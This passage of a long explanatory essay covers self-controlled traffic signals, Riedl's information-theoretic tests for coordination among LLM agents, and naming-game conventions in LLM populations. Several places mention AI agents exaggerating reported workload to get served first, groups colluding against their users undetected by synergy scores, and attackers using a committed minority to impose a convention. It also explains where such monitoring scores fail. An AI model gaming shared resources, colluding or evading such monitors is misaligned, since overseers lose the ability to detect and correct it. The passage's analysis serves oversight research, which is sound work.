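Their remedy is a second rule at each junction, which puts a stream on a waiting list when its queue reaches a threshold. While the list has anyone on it, the junction ignores the ranking and serves the list in order. A stream leaves the list when its queue has cleared or its green has reached a maximum length. The threshold is

a × T × (M − z) / (M − T)

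where a is the stream's average arrival rate, T is the interval within which it should normally get green, and M is the longest interval allowed. The variable z is the interval that would result from serving the stream next, counted from the end of its last green to the end of the new one. For a side street with 180 cars an hour, a T of 120 seconds and an M of 180, the threshold is 12 cars at 60 seconds, six at 120 and three at 150. At 180 seconds it is zero, so the street gets its turn even if hardly anyone is waiting.

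The maximum greens have to satisfy two conditions. Each must be long enough for the cars that arrive on average during T, and all of them together, with the setup times, must fit into T. That is possible only if

T ≥ S / (1 − U)

where S is the sum of the setup times and U is the utilisation. For two streets with five seconds of setup each, a utilisation of 0.6 requires a T of at least 25 seconds, and a utilisation of 0.9 requires 100. At 1.0 no value is large enough.

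The same formula gives the shortest workable cycle for an ordinary fixed plan. Lämmer and Helbing conclude that their signals are stable whenever a fixed plan with cycle T would be, so under their assumptions giving up the central plan does not reduce how much traffic the junctions can handle.

In the single-junction simulations, the second rule alone was stable but produced longer queues than a fixed cycle. The combination produced shorter queues than the fixed cycle at every level of traffic. It also kept queues bounded in the two-junction network that had broken down, under the same inflow.

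### Delays in simulations and on a street in Lucerne

Lämmer and Helbing also simulated an irregular grid of 81 junctions. Their signals kept queues substantially shorter than a fixed cycle did until the inflow reached 18,700 cars an hour, when the first junctions ran out of capacity and neither method could stop the queues from growing. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the fixed plan started its cycles at random times and so had no green waves.

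Helbing and Lammer report that, in a later simulation of central Dresden, self-timed signals reduced both the average travel time and its variance compared with a stronger baseline, an adaptive controller with green waves. In a simulation of a difficult part of the city, TU Dresden (2009) reported that public transport waited less than half as long at signals, cars got through 9% faster than with a classic green wave, and pedestrians waited a third less. Another group, Kühnel, Thunig and Nagel, rebuilt the algorithm in different software and confirmed the overall results at one junction (*Implementing an adaptive traffic signal control algorithm in an agent-based transport simulation*). But Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel found that the published version could not handle realistic streets, and had to add minimum green times and support for several lanes per signal and short periods of overload.

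The field evidence comes from two neighbouring junctions in Lucerne, on a street with about 18,000 vehicles and 700 buses a day. In January 2020 the city ran its existing signals for one week and self-controlled signals for another. The existing signals already responded to traffic, so this was a harder test than a comparison with a fixed cycle. The table gives average waits from the city's short report, *Praxistest Selbst-Steuerung* (Stadt Luzern, 2020).

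| | Kellerstrasse junction | Werkhofstrasse junction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 35 s → 29 s | 37 s → 23 s |
| Pedestrians | 31 s → 22 s | 35 s → 34 s |
| Public transport | 4 s → 3 s | 12 s → 6 s |
| Pedestrian waits over 60 s | 86% fewer | 61% fewer |

Genser, Neuenschwander and Kouvelas (2020), researchers at ETH Zurich, analysed the trial in *Wirkungsanalyse Selbst-Steuerung*. They checked that traffic in the two weeks was very similar, and found that with the new system the signals stopped approaching cars abruptly about a quarter less often. The city kept the new system. The trial was small, with one week per method at two junctions, so it provides little evidence about how a whole network would behave.

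Lucerne also used a later version of the method. According to *Praxistest in Luzern zeigt* (Karrer, Bartsch and colleagues, 2021), this version generates about 10,000 possible timings a second and picks the one with the least waiting and stopping over the next two minutes. The trial therefore supports the general approach of optimising locally within limits, but it doesn't test the 2008 stability condition. Lämmer co-wrote the article and is a founder of the company that sells the system.

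The city can steer this version without writing a timetable. It can set hard constraints, such as which lights may never be green together, and give more weight to a pedestrian's wait than to a driver's. It can also rank rules by importance, for example that a bus keeps its green until it has passed or that pedestrians get green within 60 seconds. A rule applies only when it doesn't conflict with those ranked above it, so a time limit set this way is less strict than the maximum interval in the 2008 design. The ranking determines who waits for whom, and in Lucerne anyone who objects to it can raise it with the city.

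These signals are harder to explain than ones that follow a timetable. Lämmer and Helbing found that average waits were quite predictable, while the order and length of the greens were basically unpredictable. In the grid, the intervals between greens clustered at multiples of about 18 seconds, a rhythm that nobody had programmed. An engineer can still explain a single green fairly easily if the junction stores its forecasts, rankings and waiting list. Most drivers would be satisfied with "The side street had reached its limit of six cars." Explaining the 18-second rhythm would require simulating the whole grid.

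### The observer/controller design

The second rule is a simple case of a general design from organic computing, a field in which researchers try to build machines that adapt and organise themselves somewhat as living things do. *Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems* (2018) describes a productive system that does the work, an observer that measures its state, and a controller that changes its settings. The productive system runs by itself, and the controller intervenes only when the measurements show a need. In Lämmer and Helbing's junction, the queue count serves as the observer and the waiting list as the controller.

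*Organic Traffic Control* (Prothmann, 2011) applies the full design to road junctions. An ordinary signal controller runs the lights. The observer measures traffic on each turning, and a second controller looks for a stored signal plan that suits it. If there is none, an evolutionary search generates variants of existing plans, tests them in a traffic simulation and stores the best for use on the road. The second controller also updates each plan's rating based on how it performs in practice.

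Prothmann uses the simulation because a junction that learned by trial and error on the road would expose real drivers to its mistakes. But fixed schedules cannot cover every situation. During a World Cup match between Germany and England in June 2010, traffic on a main road in Karlsruhe fell far below that of a normal Sunday, although the match was in South Africa.

The protection here is weaker than in the 2008 method. Prothmann acknowledges that evolutionary search doesn't guarantee a good result, and a plan that does well in simulation can do badly on the road if the simulation is inaccurate. But the design doesn't depend on one particular formula for choosing greens, so engineers can add it to their existing signals. *Self-Adaptive Systems in Organic Computing* (2018) describes a further version in which neighbouring junctions also work together without a central computer. Prothmann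 evaluated the junctions in simulation, so the waits measured in Lucerne are better evidence of how supervised local control affects delays on real streets.

### What the stability result assumes

The condition T ≥ S / (1 − U) depends on the average arrival rates, which set the utilisation and the thresholds. Lämmer and Helbing take these rates as known, along with the share of cars making each turn or going straight on. They assume that drivers do not change their routes in response to the signals and that the junction has enough capacity. If it doesn't, the second rule serves each stream in turn and the maximum interval still holds, but the queues grow.

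The model also ignores the space a queue takes up. On a real street, a long queue can reach back to the previous junction and block cars going elsewhere. *Self-Healing Road Networks* (Rausch, Lämmer and Treiber, 2018) addresses this problem during accidents and other incidents. Its signals shorten or skip the greens that lead into a congested road and give the time to directions that are still clear.

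These assumptions are reasonable for cars on most days, but much less reasonable for agents that learn. If better signals make a route faster, more drivers will choose it, and the average used to set the thresholds will be out of date. In the two-street example, a rise in utilisation from 0.6 to 0.9 quadruples the shortest workable interval. Drivers usually change their habits slowly enough for engineers to measure the new average. A population of AI agents may change its behaviour faster than anyone can re-estimate the average, and the limit itself may cause that change.

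A car cannot easily make a detector count it as ten cars, but a program with its own aims can exaggerate the workload it reports to get served first. The stability result also requires every junction to follow both rules. Lämmer and Helbing compare junctions that optimise only for themselves to the selfish agents of game theory, whose separate choices can leave all of them worse off. A city can prevent this by installing the same program in every signal it owns, but nobody can do that for a market or a network of AI agents built by different companies.

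The maximum interval is easier to transfer to such systems than the bound on queues, because enforcing it requires a clock and control over who is served next, but no forecast of what the agents will do. Someone must have that control, though. If nobody can rewrite the agents, the limit has to be enforced by the environment they share, as when exchanges pause trading across a whole market, or by a separate monitor, as in some proposals for networks of AI agents.

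## A guessing game: measuring whether a group is more than its members

An overseer of language-model agents usually doesn't know how the agents affect one another, whereas engineers who install self-timed signals know how neighbouring junctions do, because people wrote the rules. Ten agents with the same task may be working as a team or just side by side. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a simple game and statistical tests to tell the difference. The tests look for synergy, which is information that several agents carry jointly and none carries alone.

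### Ten agents and a hidden number

In the game, each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many others are playing. After each round they hear only whether the total was too high or too low. Goldstone and colleagues developed the game for people, who can solve it reliably by settling into different roles.

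The game is hard because agents with the same strategy make the same guesses. Suppose the target is 204 and all ten agents use binary search, always guessing the middle of the range that remains. They all start at 25, for a total of 250. Their next guesses of 12, 18, 21, 19 and 20 give totals of 120, 180, 210, 190 and 200. Each agent has now found that 20 is too low and 21 is too high, and there is no whole number in between. The group can succeed only if the agents stop behaving alike, for example if four guess 21 and six guess 20.

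Success doesn't prove that the agents coordinated, though. If every agent tossed a coin to choose between 20 and 21, then in about one round in five, exactly four would choose 21. In Riedl's preliminary trials with 7,150 groups, raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about half. Each extra member reduced the odds by about 8%.

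In the main experiment, Riedl gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 three different sets of instructions and ran 200 groups with each. In the Plain condition, agents received the rules and an instruction to use binary search. In the Persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The ToM condition, named for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, kept the personas and added a prompt to think about what the other agents might guess and what roles they might play. No group received this prompt without personas, so the experiment cannot show what the prompt would do alone.

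With GPT-4.1, success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Riedl then ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models, with the following success rates.

| Model | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Most groups of the smallest model, Llama 8B, alternated between guessing too high and too low. Agents using Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, kept repeating the same reasoning when one number had been too low and the next too high, often without recognising that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it. All five models are well behind today's best, so these rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

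With three of the four models, ToM groups succeeded less often than Persona groups, so any evidence that the ToM prompt made agents better at working together has to come from how they played.

### Information that only a pair has

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. A witness who always reports the toss correctly provides 1 bit of information about it, while one who guesses provides none.

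When there are two sources, A and B, partial information decomposition divides their total information about an outcome into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source alone. Unique information is available from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together.

Suppose A and B are random bits and the outcome is whether they differ.

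| A | B | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

Someone who sees only A or only B still has even odds of guessing right, but someone who sees both knows the answer. Each bit alone therefore provides no information, and the two together provide 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

Most cases are less clear. Measuring the information from A, from B and from both together gives three numbers for four unknown parts, so we need another rule to decide how much is redundant. A common rule is to take the smaller of the amounts that A and B provide alone.

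Different rules can give different amounts of synergy for the same system. Suppose the outcome is 1 only if both bits are 1. Together the two bits then provide 0.81 bits of information about the outcome, and each alone provides 0.31. Under the minimum rule, 0.31 bits are redundant and 0.5 are synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) applies another method to the same case. That method measures how much one can disclose about the outcome without disclosing anything about either bit, and it gives 0.31 bits of synergy.

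### Tests for pairs, whole groups and trios

Riedl first compared each guess with an equal share of the target. If the target is 204, an equal share is 20.4, so a guess of 25 counts as 4.6 too high. For the tests, Riedl then sorted these values into two classes, high and low.

The pairwise test measures how well two agents' current guesses predict what both will guess next, and how much of that information is synergistic. A group of ten has 45 pairs, and the group's score is the median across them.

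The group-level test comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*. It requires a variable that describes the whole group, such as the centre of a flock. Riedl used the group's error, the total minus the target. The score is

information from the group variable about its own next value − sum of the information from each agent about that next value

Suppose two agents always show the same bit, and that bit stays the same from one round to the next. Half of the runs start with 0 and half with 1. The shared bit predicts its own next value perfectly, which contributes 1 bit to the score. But each agent alone also predicts it perfectly, so the formula subtracts 1 bit per agent, and the score is 1 − 2 = −1. With ten such agents, the formula would subtract the same bit ten times, and the score would be −9.

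Now suppose that each agent's bit is random in every round, but the two bits either always match or always differ. The current value of the group variable, "same or different", still predicts its next value perfectly, while neither agent's bit alone helps predict it, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. An observer who watched only one agent would see random bits, even though the pair follows a strict rule.

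The three-agent test measures how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, and how much better they predict it than the best pair's guesses do. Riedl took the median over all 120 possible trios. A gain over the best pair means that no pair's guesses contain all the predictive information in the three. The gain isn't necessarily synergy, because the third agent's guesses may add separate information.

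These measures all tend to overestimate information in short games. Suppose two unrelated coins are tossed ten times, each shows five heads, and they happen to agree in eight tosses. The formula gives 0.28 bits of mutual information between them. Riedl therefore recalculated the scores on shuffled versions of each game, usually 200. One kind of shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the total but breaks up stable roles. The other rearranges short blocks of rounds, which breaks most links over time. A group passes if its real score is higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

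Riedl also subtracted the median shuffled score from each group's real score and tested whether the corrected scores in each condition tended to be above zero. Some versions of the tests first removed steady trends from the guesses. Others compared the agents with simulated players that follow binary search mechanically and so do not coordinate.

### What the tests found

| Test, with GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | ToM |
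|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that passed the pairwise test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Corrected group-level scores above zero | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weaker evidence |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Three agents predict it better than the best pair | Slightly | No | No |

Riedl concludes that groups in all three conditions showed emergence. For the group-level test, this conclusion rests entirely on pooling the groups. Only about 3.5% of them passed individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but the combined result had a probability below 10^−16 of arising by chance. A slight tendency across hundreds of groups can be clear in the pooled data even when it is undetectable in any one group. The combined test found no evidence of emergence in the Llama 8B groups, although about as many of them (3.3%) passed individually.

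The three-agent test gave the clearest difference between conditions. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error only in the ToM groups. The best pair predicted it just as well, so Riedl attributes the result to agents aligning in pairs rather than to a pattern that needs three.

A separate analysis, which did not use information theory, looked for lasting differences between agents, such as one agent consistently guessing lower than the rest. More groups had such differences in the Persona condition than in Plain, and still more had them in ToM. It didn't seem to matter which personas a group received.

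The link to success is weaker. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs members who pursue the same goal and also contribute different things. Riedl also tested whether the ToM prompt improved success by increasing synergy, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). These questions are hard to study because groups that succeed early leave little data. Riedl used only the first ten rounds for this analysis, and about 23% of the games had already ended by then.

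The results support the claim that the prompts changed how distinct the agents' roles were and how well a few agents' guesses predicted the group's error. This is narrower than Riedl's description of the prompts as turning "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives". The finding is still useful, because success rates alone would not have revealed these changes.

### How a score can mislead

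With only two classes, a guess slightly above the dividing line counts the same as one far above it. When Riedl repeated the pairwise test with three classes, the result depended on the baseline. When steady trends were removed and the games were compared with shuffled ones, Plain and Persona groups showed synergy and ToM groups did not. When the baseline was the mechanical binary searchers, only ToM groups showed synergy. Riedl reasonably considers the second comparison stricter, but an overseer who had run only the first would have reached the opposite conclusion about which groups were coordinating from one who had run only the second.

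Finer classes also need more data. With two classes, the pairwise test has to estimate the frequency of 16 combinations of current and next guesses. With three classes there are 81, and many games last far fewer than 81 rounds.

Coarse classes also make a positive group-level score less trustworthy. Rosas and colleagues prove that a positive score implies synergy, but their proof assumes that the agents' recorded states contain everything relevant in the group variable. Ten labels of "high" or "low" do not determine the group's total, so a positive score can arise because the labels discarded information that a single agent's exact guess would have provided.

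The pairwise test can also show synergy between unrelated agents. If two such agents each keep repeating their own last guess, high or low, each provides 1 bit about the next pair of guesses, and together they provide 2 bits. Intuitively, all of this is unique information. But the minimum rule counts 1 bit as redundant because both agents provide the same amount, which leaves 1 bit of "synergy". The rule that Riedl mainly used gives the same result here. A shuffled baseline corrects for this only if it preserves each agent's own habits, and shuffling blocks of two rounds only partly preserves them.

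The score also often misses emergence. Rosas and colleagues point out that a negative group-level score does not rule out emergence, because redundancy can hide it. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, found this in ten fish visibly schooling in a tank. With the centre of the school as the group variable, the average score was −0.01. When they added back the information shared by all the fish, which the formula had subtracted too often, the score rose to 0.98. In a simulated flock whose members did not avoid one another, the same correction changed the score from −1.39 to 0.66. It correctly gives 0 for the two copying agents above.

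But the correction requires choosing a rule for redundancy, and Sas and colleagues used the minimum rule. The correction can also change the ranking, as it did when the uncorrected score was highest for a flock with moderate avoidance and the fully corrected score was highest for the rigid flock without avoidance. The main reason to believe the corrected score for the fish is that people can see them schooling, and an overseer of AI agents will often have no such independent check.

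The result also depends on the choice of group variable. Riedl's choice was natural because the game is about the error. Most real systems have many candidates, and agents could coordinate closely on something the overseer didn't think to measure.

Finally, none of the scores proves that one agent influenced another, because all ten agents hear the same answer after each round, and this alone can make their guesses move together. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the experiment provides evidence that they caused the differences between conditions. Finding out how the agents affected one another would require changing one agent's guesses and observing the others.

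### Should claims of emergence rest on such measures?

AI researchers speak of emergence or synergy when a model develops an unexpected ability, when a team of agents outperforms its members, or when a person and an AI system succeed together where each would fail alone. Without a shared definition, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas proposed calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. A team whose success came entirely from one strong member would not qualify.

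They ask researchers to report which parts, outcome, time step, redundancy rule and baseline they used. They also ask researchers to check their method on cases with known answers, such as copied bits and bits that differ, and to treat a negative group-level score as inconclusive. These requests are sensible, and several address the problems described above.

Riedl and Rosas also distinguish detecting synergy from locating it, establishing its causes, controlling it and predicting it. Researchers went beyond detection in language models by removing components that carried mostly synergistic information. This harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant components did. The result is much better evidence than a score alone because it comes from an intervention.

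Riedl and Rosas define synergy broadly enough to include cases that many people would hesitate to call emergence. If an AI system's question reminds someone of an answer they already knew, the result counts as synergy because the answer appeared only when the person and the system interacted.

The decomposition itself also faces a mathematical objection. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2025) shows that for some systems, any decomposition that meets a set of standard requirements must have parts that add up to more than the whole. Its example is three bits, the third of which records whether the first two differ. Any two of them determine the third, so the three together contain only 2 bits of information. But each bit can be worked out only from the other two jointly, which makes 1 bit of synergy for each, or 3 in total. Riedl's pairwise test avoids this problem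 because it has only two sources, but a full decomposition for ten agents would have to give up at least one of the requirements.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rules for redundancy have incompatible aims and that none is best for every purpose. They also accept that simpler measures are often more practical, and defend the decomposition mainly as a way to clarify what those measures capture. This use of it is easier to justify than relying on any particular number.

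Some of the disagreement is about the word "causal". Rosas and colleagues call a group variable causally emergent if it helps predict the system's future in a way that no single part does. When the data come from passive observation, "causal" means only that earlier states help predict later ones. They state that their theory is about predictive power, which is different from explaining why the system behaves as it does.

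Erik Hoel uses the same term for a different idea, that a coarse description of a system can capture stronger causal relationships than a detailed one. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The positions of all the particles in the room would predict the reading, but many other arrangements would have produced it too, so the room's temperature is a better causal explanation.

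Hoel's original measure is how much a system's current state reveals about its next one when the system is set to each possible state equally often. Suppose a system in state A, B or C is equally likely to be in any of those three next, while a system in D stays there. The measure is then 0.81 bits. If we merge A, B and C into one state and set the system to each of the two remaining states equally often, we get 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher only because the system now starts in D in half the trials instead of a quarter. If that share stays at a quarter, the coarse description also gives 0.81 bits.

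The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a version of this objection. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) replies that the effect also appears with many other measures of causation and other ways of weighting the states. Hoel has since replaced the original measure with one based on whether causes are sufficient and necessary for their effects. It still weights all states at a given level equally. Rosas and colleagues object that such weightings can include transitions that the system never makes.

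Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, also doubts that the idea is radical, since even a strict reductionist would agree that higher-level descriptions help us predict things and tell useful causal stories. His objection, like the philosophical one to weak emergence, matters little for oversight.

### What an overseer could learn from a score

These scores are most useful to developers who can run hundreds of trial groups before release. They could compare two versions of a prompt, as Riedl did, and look more closely if one makes the agents' behaviour much more interdependent. The tests could also reveal coordination that checks on individual agents would miss, as with the two agents whose bits looked random.

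For a single group already at work, the scores are much less informative. Riedl's group-level test flagged fewer groups than chance would, so an overseer who relied on it would miss most coordinating groups and could have little trust in the few it did flag. A low score doesn't show that a group is safe either, because agents that all copy one another get strongly negative scores, and copying can be dangerous if they all make the same mistake.

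A high score doesn't show that anything is wrong. A helpful team and a group of agents colluding against their users could have the same score, because the calculation doesn't measure whether the outcome is good. The score also doesn't identify which agent to stop, since working out how much each agent contributed to an outcome requires a different method.

The tests need only a record of what each agent did in each round, so an overseer could apply them to agents from different companies without seeing inside any of the models. If the first choice of group variable turned out to be poor, the overseer could try another using the same record.

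## The naming game: conventions that no agent chose

In the naming game, agents earn points only by picking the same name as their partner, whereas Riedl's agents failed when they all guessed alike. A whole population can settle on one name this way. The name is then a convention, which agents follow because the others do, like driving on the left. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the game and found that a population can strongly favour one of two names even when agents tested alone choose between them evenly.

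### Picking the same letter as a stranger

At each step a program pairs two agents at random, and each names a letter from a list. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent then sees its partner's letter, and it remembers both choices and the points from its last five encounters. The standard game has 24 agents and ten letters, and the program shuffles the list every time so that being listed first doesn't favour any particular letter.

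Nobody told the agents that they belonged to a population or rewarded them for agreeing as a group. The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", which suggested that an agent's partner was always the same.

The researchers used Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and built each population from copies of one model. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over. All populations except those of Llama 2, the oldest model, agreed on a letter by round 15. By then the average agent had played at most about thirty times. Populations of 200 agents took about as many rounds to agree, and populations also agreed when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

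When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, Llama 3 populations settled on A, which individual agents also overwhelmingly preferred. The results were more surprising when the only choices were Q and M.

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Populations settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

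No single-agent figure differs significantly from an even split. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the preference that appears only in the population a collective bias. The evidence for it is weaker for Claude than for the Llama models, because coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about one time in twelve.

### How an even start leads to M

The preference comes from how agents respond to their memories. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 the histories an agent is most likely to have after one or two encounters and recorded how often it then chose M.

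After one encounter, an agent that matched its partner almost always repeats its letter, and an agent that did not match almost always switches to its partner's. Averaged over the four possible histories, the chance that an agent chooses M is 48.7%, so agents still show no significant preference.

The preference appears in the third encounter. Suppose agent 1 plays Q and agent 2 plays M. They fail, so agent 1 switches to M and agent 2 to Q. Each then meets a new partner and fails again, because agent 1's partner plays Q and agent 2's plays M. The two agents now have mirror-image memories.

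| | First encounter | Second encounter | Chance of playing M next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | played Q, saw M | played M, saw Q | 55% |
| Agent 2 | played M, saw Q | played Q, saw M | 85% |

Both agents have played each letter once and seen each letter once. If the model treated the letters alike, the two agents' chances of playing M would add up to 100%, but they add up to 140%. If these agents meet, the probability that both play M is 0.55 × 0.85, or 0.47, and the probability that both play Q is 0.45 × 0.15, or 0.07, so a match on M is nearly seven times as likely as a match on Q.

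Across the eight most likely histories, the chance of M in the third encounter averages 56%. Most of M's lead over Q comes from the two memories in the table, and feedback then enlarges it. A match requires both agents to pick the same letter, so if 56% of choices are M, matches on M are about 1.6 times as common as matches on Q. At 70%, they are more than five times as common. Agents tend to repeat a letter that has just worked, so each match makes the next match on the same letter more likely.

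The ants' rule treated both branches alike, so chance decided which one they settled on. Llama 3.1 does not treat Q and M alike, so the feedback keeps pushing towards the same label. Why the model responds so differently to mirror-image memories is unclear. Fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, does not seem to be responsible, because a version without it also developed a preference between two labels that it initially chose about equally often.

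### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. They looked for the smallest minority that could make the whole population switch.

| Model | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
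| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations that started in agreement on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. Llama 2 populations gave up M only when committed agents made up two thirds of the population, whereas one in five was enough with Claude. An ordinary agent in that Llama 2 population would meet a committed one in about 70% of its encounters, so three or four of the five encounters in its memory would usually favour Q.

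In similar experiments with people, a minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and could estimate a threshold for seven. Two switched at 20% and five needed 30% or more, so none fell within the human range of 21 to 25%. In two other models, none of the minorities tested overturned the convention.

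An attacker could use a committed minority to impose a harmful convention, and an overseer could use one to remove it. Either would need to measure how large the minority must be for the particular model and convention, because thresholds measured in people are a poor guide.

### The 1,000 agents that agreed without a reward

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reports on a different experiment, which readers could easily confuse with the naming game because both appeared in the journal *Science Advances*. The experiment comes from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). Its agents start evenly divided between two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z". The program picks one agent at a time, shows it what every other agent supports, and asks which it wants to support. The agents have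 no memory, earn no points and receive no instruction to agree. Each gets about ten turns.

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. Nine of the ten models tested roughly followed the same formula, which physicists use for magnets:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × m))

P is the chance that an agent supports the first opinion, and m is that opinion's lead, meaning its share of the group minus the second opinion's share. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, m is 0.2, and an agent has a 55% chance of joining the majority if β is 0.5, 60% if β is 1, and 82% if β is 3.75. As with the ants, a lead grows only if the majority opinion attracts more than its current share of new choices, which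 requires β to be above 1.

For full agreement, according to De Marzo and colleagues, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β falls as the group grows, so beyond a certain size agreement becomes extremely unlikely. They put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tried. The evidence at that size is limited, since they timed GPT-4 Turbo's agreement in only one run.

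These agents also had more than local information. Each saw a complete list of the others' opinions, which is closer to voting after reading a poll than to meeting strangers in pairs. The researchers kept swapping the names of the opinions at random to cancel out any preference between them, so the experiment shows that agents follow a majority but not which option they would favour. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo sensibly told Dolan (2026) that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

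In a follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) used opinions with real content, such as support for renewable energy or fossil fuels, and found that a group can get stuck on a position it would not have reached from an even start. In one simulation, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones, and the group changed its position and kept the new one after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues describe the number of agents needed to tip a group as small, although 35 is not small relative to 50. The finding still matters for oversight, because removing the agents that caused a problem may not undo it.

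### Testing populations as well as agents

An auditor who asked single Llama 3.1 agents to choose between Q and M would find no bias and might approve them, even though every population of 24 such agents would settle on M. Testing agents after one encounter would not help either, because Q is slightly ahead at that stage. Baronchelli (2026) writes in *Who governs the swarm?* that one could inspect every agent and still miss the preference that ends up governing the group.

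The population in the test also has to be the right size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, on four models. Interaction could amplify or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where there was none. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Single GPT-4o agents showed no preference between "White" and "African", but populations of them did.

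| Number of GPT-4o agents | Populations settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A test with ten agents would have shown a moderate preference and given little warning that a population of 1,000 would always choose the same word. The population size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A result for one model also may not apply to another. Given "her" and "his", two models settled on "her" and two on "his", though single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

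These tests can require little computation. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated whole populations from the stored answers. Single agents therefore contain the information needed to predict the bias, but predicting it requires a simulation, as in Bedau's definition of weak emergence. This method soon becomes impractical as the number of words grows. With ten words, there are about ten billion possible memories, so an auditor would have to run the population itself.

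Baronchelli argues that people authorise each bargain their agents make, but that nobody chose the terms on which the agents converge. High prices that pricing algorithms reach without an agreement are another example. But such outcomes can still be foreseeable. If a large population of a given model always settles on the same word, the company that deploys it could have found this out beforehand by simulation, and it would be reasonable to hold the company responsible for not checking.

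### Asking the agents why

Unlike an ant, a language model can be asked why it made a choice, such as M. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conversable Complexity* that this makes populations of such agents unusually easy to study for something so complex. Researchers can also read the agents' messages and examine the files and other traces they leave in a shared environment. Since a model's account of itself can be wrong, Najarro and colleagues recommend checking the answers against other kinds of evidence.

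In the naming game, an agent in a settled population could truthfully say that it chose M because M had worked in its last five encounters. This answer would help someone predict the agent's next choice, but it wouldn't explain why the population settled on M, because an agent in a population that had settled on Q would give the same reason for choosing Q. The agent can't know why its population settled on M, because it has seen only its own encounters and doesn't know that there is a population.

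The order of the text is also a problem, because a language model writes in sequence and each piece of text can depend only on what came before. Flint Ashery and colleagues told agents to name their letter first and give a reason afterwards, so that the wording of the reason could not influence the choice. The reason may still be correct, but it cannot have been a step towards the choice. The researchers also limited each answer to six tokens, or fragments of words, which left hardly any room for a reason.

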